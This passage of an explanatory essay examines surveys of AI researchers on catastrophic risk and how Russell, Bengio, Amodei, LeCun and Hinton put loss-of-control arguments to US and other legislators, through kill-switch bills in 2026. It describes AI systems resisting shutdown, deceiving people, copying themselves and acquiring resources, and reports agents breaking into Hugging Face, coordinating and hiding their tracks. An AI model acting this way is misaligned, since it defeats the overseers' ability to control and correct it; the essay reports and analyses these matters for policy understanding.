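Suppose AI Impacts invites 20,000 researchers, 2,000 reply, and 1,020 of those (51%) are worried, meaning they give disaster at least a 10% chance. If worried researchers are as likely to reply as the others, 51% of everyone invited is worried. If they are twice as likely to reply, about 15% of them answered and 7.5% of the rest did, and only 34% of those invited are worried. If they are half as likely to reply, about 68% are worried. A bigger survey with the same response rate wouldn't narrow this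 range.

These surveys could plausibly be biased in either direction. Field points out that people already interested in safety may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its newest sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

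An extreme case of self-selection comes from a public event on AI risk at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience answered a version of AI Impacts' question before the event, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. Self-selection doesn't account for the whole gap between this result and AI Impacts', because the audience were not AI researchers and the wording, format and date also differed.

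AI Impacts took precautions against nonresponse bias. In the 2025 journal version of the paper on the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule it out, because nobody knows the opinions of the people who didn't respond.

### Support for safety research

The least disputed result is that most researchers want society to give safety research a higher priority. In 2016, 48% wanted a higher priority and 12% a lower one, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). A separate survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found 68% in favour of a higher priority. AI Impacts found 70% in 2023 and 72% in its latest round.

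This support is little evidence that respondents accept the classical argument or Russell's. AI Impacts defines safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, and its examples range from studying long-term existential risk to making algorithms easier to understand. Half of the respondents in the newest round put the chance of disaster below 10%, and many of them must be among the 72%. They may want more research for the reason given in the 2015 open letter, that AI systems should do what people want.

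Support for research does not mean support for slowing down. In 2023, 35% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. In the newest round, both shares were 34%, but the share who wanted much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%.

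## How the arguments are put to legislators

Legislators usually hear from a handful of invited researchers, whereas surveys cover thousands. On 25 July 2023 a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee invited Russell, Bengio and Amodei. The official record, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), contains their sworn statements of a few minutes each and about two hours of questions. Each also submitted a much longer written statement, so readers can compare how the same argument appears in the technical papers, the written evidence and the spoken testimony.

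The three agreed with one another more than researchers in the field do, and no witness that day thought the danger negligible. Two months earlier, all three had signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### Present harms first

Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, begins with biased decisions, manipulation by social media, disinformation and lost jobs. He then describes newer dangers, such as chatbots that help people make pathogens or that invent legal cases, and discusses the loss of human control only near the end. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, describes three scenarios. In the first, somebody uses AI as a weapon; in the second, a tool does harm by accident, like a loan program biased against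 people of colour; and in the third, humans lose control of AI.

Bengio starts with harms that nobody disputes, which is good advocacy, and he also uses them as evidence. He says that the gap between what designers intend and what a system does already appears when a chatbot insults a user, and could become catastrophic in a more capable system. The two are less closely linked than he suggests, because a loan program usually discriminates as a result of skewed training data, whereas a system that resists being switched off has to plan. A senator could accept everything Bengio wrote about bias and still doubt the third scenario.

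In his spoken testimony, Russell covered present harms in one sentence and then turned to the problem of controlling AI. Amodei grouped the risks by how soon they might arise and focused on the medium-term ones, warning that within two or three years AI might supply the missing steps in making biological weapons.

### Which premises reached the senators

| Premise | Written statements | Spoken statements |
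|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines beyond human level | Both men | Both men |
| 2. Rapid self-improvement | Neither relies on it | Absent |
| 3. Goal independence | Bengio at length | Absent |
| 4. Shared subgoals | Both, briefly | Absent |
| 5. Goals hard to specify and instil | Both at length | Both |
| 6. Lasting takeover | Both | Both, in a phrase or a quotation |
| 7. Extinction | Russell uses the word; Bengio writes of disempowering humanity | Neither uses the word |

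Premise 4 lost the most detail when it was put to legislators, and neither Russell nor Bengio explained it in spoken testimony. Russell's technical argument for it is that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. His written statement keeps only the conclusion, that more intelligent systems can pre-empt interference, acquire resources and deceive people in pursuit of an objective. Bengio gives the premise a paragraph and a comparison with the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and insists that it is "sound and real computer science".

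In his opening remarks, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had read the written statements, described a device "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off". The scientists claim that this resistance can arise without anyone programming it, so Congress could not prevent it simply by forbidding such programming.

Russell also didn't tell the senators about his own remedy, which is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. He said that he preferred methods with mathematical guarantees and that researchers would one day develop provably safe AI. His remedy exists only in small experiments, so a law couldn't easily require it.

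Russell was also less cautious in speech than in writing. He wrote that "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" that recommender systems manipulate their users, and added that the platforms' secrecy made large-scale experiments impossible. When he spoke, he said that the algorithms had learned to maximise clicks by manipulating people and polarising societies. Two days later, researchers published the Facebook and Instagram experiments, which had found no significant change in polarisation. Those experiments don't refute him, but they do show that he had stated a hypothesis as a finding. They went ahead only because Meta cooperated, which supports his request for a legal right of access to the platforms' data.

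### Analogies for lawmakers

Russell illustrated the problem with giving an AI a fixed objective using the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Bengio compared setting a goal for an AI to writing a contract. Company A states the goal and company B supplies the competence to achieve it, so the two are separate. Company A can't list every circumstance in advance, so company B can keep to the letter of the contract while defeating its purpose. Bengio said that any lawmaker who has watched people exploit a loophole will recognise the problem.

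Lawmakers know they can close a loophole later. Bengio answers that people tend to fix loopholes only after someone has exploited them, and that with a superhuman AI there may be few chances to fix them. The comparison with contracts doesn't support that part of the argument, which depends on the AI being too powerful to correct.

To show how software could do physical harm, Bengio asked whether it would be impossible for a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account to copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud, or hire people to act for it. The questions put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the AI couldn't do these things, but they assume a superhuman AI, so they give no reason for worry to a reader who doubts that one is coming.

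Russell compared AI with industries and products that governments already regulate, including nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches. In each case the seller has to show that the product is safe. He said sandwiches had far more rules than AI. He also said nuclear regulators once tolerated one major core accident every 10,000 years, later one every million years, and now one every ten million.

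Engineers can design reactors to meet a numerical safety target because they understand how reactors fail. Russell conceded that nobody knows how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten humanity's existence. A regulator who demanded proof of safety would therefore block many harmless systems too. Russell accepted this, writing "so be it" if providers can't show that their systems meet the criteria.

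### From premises to requests

| Claim | Request |
|---|---|
| Many people could misuse a capable system | Bengio: license companies and people with access, and limit the release of trained models |
| Nobody can state a goal completely, and closing loopholes one by one may be too slow | Bengio: independent audits, and strict rules or bans on highly advanced systems built with methods that risk emergent goals, such as reinforcement learning |
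| Nobody knows what goals language models have picked up from human text | Russell: force companies to withdraw any system that breaks basic rules |
| A system might copy itself or break into other computers | Russell: a compulsory kill switch; Bengio: limits on what capable systems can do online |
| Some people will ignore the rules | Bengio: secure laboratories in several countries to develop defences |
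| Testers can't yet detect every dangerous behaviour | Amodei: public money for measurement, and outside tests before release |

Russell expected the threat of withdrawal to make companies spend some of their own money on understanding how their products worked. He estimated that investors were putting about $10 billion a month into companies trying to build general-purpose AI, an amount no government agency could match. This is a good argument for cases like defamation or advice on weapons, but a recall comes too late for a machine that has already escaped. Carey's problem applies to the kill switch, because people need it most when the rest of the system is badly built. Russell's most direct answer was to change computers themselves so that they would run only programs that had been proved safe.

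Bengio told the senators that, by his calculations, the right regulation might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely. He didn't explain the figure, but his written statement lists four conditions for major harm: people's access to the system, its misalignment, its intellectual power and the scope of its actions. If the probability of harm were the product of four independent factors, reducing each to a little under a third would be enough, since 0.316⁴ ≈ 0.01. The factors aren't independent, though, because a stolen model, for example, escapes both the rules on access and the limits on its actions.

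Three of the four conditions resemble those in Bengio's 2025 account of loss of control, except that misalignment replaces goal-directedness. The remaining condition, access, is the one a legislature can restrict most easily.

Bengio and Russell had both signed a public letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but neither asked the senators for a pause. Blumenthal raised the idea and said he didn't think it would happen.

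### What the senators asked

Five senators attended, and four of them asked questions. Only Blumenthal pursued the risk of losing control of AI. His first question was about the 2024 election, and he returned to superhuman AI in the second round.

Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, the supply of chips from Taiwan, and Kenyan workers who had been paid less than $4 an hour to screen violent text for ChatGPT. He described AI controlled by two or three corporations as a dystopia. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked election videos and telephone scams. Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and songwriters' pay, and complained that the singer Martina McBride had to refresh a Spotify country playlist 13 times before a song by a woman appeared.

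*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the hearing as focusing a surprising amount on existential risk. The witnesses and the chairman did so, but the other three questioners mostly asked about the power of companies and harms their voters already knew about.

Russell used Rutherford's "moonshine" remark about atomic energy to warn against assuming that general-purpose AI is far away. Senator Blumenthal liked the story but retold it as proof that people can do what seems impossible, like building the bomb or reaching the moon, and concluded that Congress could do "a big thing" too.

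Blumenthal took up some of the technical requests. He asked about Russell's proposal to require the ability to terminate a system, which Microsoft called "safety brakes", and Amodei agreed with it. When Blumenthal asked whether companies should have to report failures, as airlines do, all three witnesses nodded.

### The "doomsday" forum

On 6 December 2023 Russell and Bengio spoke again at a Senate forum on risk, alignment and "guarding against doomsday scenarios". Despite the forum's title, Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, still put present harms first, but he covered them more briefly and stated his conclusion more firmly. In July he had written that further progress without better safety was "likely to lead to unacceptable risk", and in December he wrote that it "presents" one. He also said that Turing had considered the problem of control insoluble, a strong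 reading of Turing's remark that people should expect the machines to take over.

He now mainly asked for one principle, that developers must demonstrate that their systems are safe before releasing them. Because "safe" was too vague, he proposed that they at least prove that a system would not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. Regulators would remove any system that did one of these things, and every copy of an open-source model would have to register itself and carry code that let a regulator switch it off.

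Taken literally, the list would have kept every leading chatbot off the market, because nobody could prove that a language model would never defame anyone. Russell knew that such proof was impossible, since he had told the senators in July that nobody understood how these models work inside. The list still sounds modest because it puts defamation beside self-replication, which gives a senator with no interest in doomsday scenarios a reason to support it.

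Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, opened with the pace of progress, recalling that in 2019 the most advanced model couldn't reliably count to ten. Andrew Ng, a member of the sceptical 2009 panel, was at the same forum. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, described AI as a general-purpose technology with many beneficial uses and wrote of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". Senators could hear scientists disagree at the forum, unlike at the July hearing.

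### LeCun's case for openness

LeCun appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023. Fourteen senators attended, according to the transcript (U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing*, 2023). LeCun introduced himself as a New York University professor and Meta's chief AI scientist (*Testimony of Yann LeCun*, 2023). He argued for the free exchange of ideas, open-source code and trained models (NYU, *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*). He also wanted governments to agree on common standards, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump (*Senate Intelligence Committee Holds AI Hearing*, 2023).

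In July, by contrast, the witnesses had warned against openly releasing the most powerful models. Bengio, who had supported open source throughout his career, quoted Hinton's question of whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. Russell compared releasing a dangerous model to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets. Amodei thought the open models released so far posed fairly limited risks, but he objected to where the trend was heading, because a company that releases a model's weights can't withdraw them or cut off a user who misuses them.

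The dispute is mainly over whether a capable model should be controlled like a bomb or shared like a scientific paper, rather than over timing. Bengio wrote in his statement that LeCun, like Hinton and himself, now thought human-level AI plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. The witnesses' answers fit their jobs, since Meta gave models away while Anthropic kept its own under control. That is a reason to examine the arguments closely, though Bengio had no such product to protect.

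### Canada and Europe

Bengio told the senators that Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was an example of flexible law, because it would set broad aims and leave the details to regulations that officials could update. In February 2024 he gave evidence on the bill to a committee of Canada's House of Commons. He repeated the forecast he had given in Washington, a few years to two decades, but his request was narrower because there was already a bill to consider. He wanted it passed quickly, and he wanted the government to set up a register of the most capable systems without waiting for the rest. The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

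Russell's July statement says that he gave the EU AI Act's early drafting team extensive analysis, advised members of the European Parliament and spoke in its committees several times. Legislators also hear evidence first given in other legislatures. In December Russell cited an estimate, taken from a witness at the UK House of Lords, that Russia's 2016 disinformation campaign, which cost about $20 million, would now cost about $1,000.

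### Hinton's briefing in 2026

In 2023 the witnesses cited real cases of present harms, but their examples of loss of control were mostly hypothetical. Bengio and Blumenthal both mentioned Auto-GPT, which let a chatbot take actions online, but Amodei said that such systems were not yet very effective and called them a taste of the future.

Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for members of Congress on 16 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed the speakers as Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the break-in. The public knows what Hinton thought mainly from his remarks to reporters afterwards.

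Hinton called the attack a "little Chernobyl" and gave Congress "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to put safeguards in place, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Amodei had told the senators in 2023 to have restraints in place by 2025 or 2026. When Hinton spoke, that period had almost run out and Senate legislation had stalled.

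Hinton's main reason was rapid self-improvement, the premise that Russell and Bengio had left out in 2023. He said AI was now "designing better AI" and would get out of control unless people slowed it down. This goes further than the research paper he signed the same month, according to which automation hadn't yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion. He also said many researchers now expected superintelligence within a few years. AI Impacts' combined forecast for machines that outdo people at every task is much later, 2042, but it is based on answers from 2024.

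In 2023 Bengio asked whether an AI could infiltrate other computers. That part of the argument is no longer hypothetical, and legislators can now read how agents did it in the attack and tried to hide their tracks. There is no real case of the later steps, in which a system keeps control and people can't take it back. The comparison with Chernobyl also overstates the attack's severity, since that accident killed people and made a region uninhabitable.

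SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a Korean report drawing on NBC News and AFP, describes the legislators' reactions. Sanders had invited both parties, but nearly everyone who came was a Democrat. Elizabeth Warren said that only minutes remained to control agents that had begun to replicate themselves. The investigators had instead described separate agents that coordinated. John Kennedy of Louisiana, the only Republican present, said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species would be enough to justify acting. This is the argument from high stakes, which doesn't require settling the probability. Kennedy doubted, however, that Congress was ready to attempt a worldwide solution.

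### From testimony to bills

The clearest documented case of testimony leading to a bill concerns liability and has little to do with loss of control. In July 2023, Blumenthal said that witnesses at two earlier hearings had argued that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, shouldn't protect AI companies. He and Hawley had introduced a bill "based on that feedback".

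There is also good evidence that Bengio influenced Blumenthal's thinking. In his opening remarks, the senator said he had concluded that a new agency should not only make rules but also fund research on countermeasures against out-of-control AI. Such research was one of the three main requests in Bengio's written statement, and Blumenthal credited the witnesses' suggestions in the same speech.

The scientists' influence on licensing proposals is harder to trace. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for AI legislation that included licences and an independent oversight body, as Russell and Bengio had wanted. But Blumenthal had already listed licensing before either of them spoke in July, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had recommended it to the same subcommittee in May. Companies were also pressing their own proposals in September, when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith,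 was a witness at the subcommittee's next hearing, held on the 12th to discuss turning such ideas into law (U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023).

In September 2025 the same two senators introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems for dangers including loss of control. Their interest in the subject had lasted, although Hawley had asked nothing about it in 2023. The bill doesn't show which of the many people who spoke to him in between changed his priorities.

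Russell's influence in Europe is also mostly presumed. Blumenthal introduced him as someone whose work had shaped the EU AI Act, and Russell did advise its drafters. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, which was the first of his spoken requests in Washington. It would take evidence from the drafters to show that his advice led to the rule.

Hinton's briefing can't have prompted the most drastic bill, a ban on superintelligence, because Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced it by 4 September (Irwin, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, 2026). Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (Global News, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, 2026). The briefing may still have helped Sanders win support for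 the bill.

The effect of the attack on Hugging Face is better documented. SBS reports that it led both parties' leaders to reopen talks on earlier proposals. Klobuchar, who had asked about scams and election videos in 2023, was now working with the Republican Ted Cruz on the talks. Cruz hoped his committee would vote on a bill about catastrophic risks, but said it was still unclear whether the parties could agree.

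Two "kill switch" bills also followed. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced one in response to the attack that would require developers of powerful models to keep the technical ability to shut them down, and would let the government order a shutdown. Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the other quickly by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul blocked it by objecting.

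In 2023, Russell asked the Senate for a kill switch to be used when a system broke into other computers, as the agents did three years later. Under his proposal, the law would make the system's behaviour trigger the shutdown automatically, while the House bill leaves the decision to the company or the government. The two proposals may share a name only because an off switch is an obvious thing to want.
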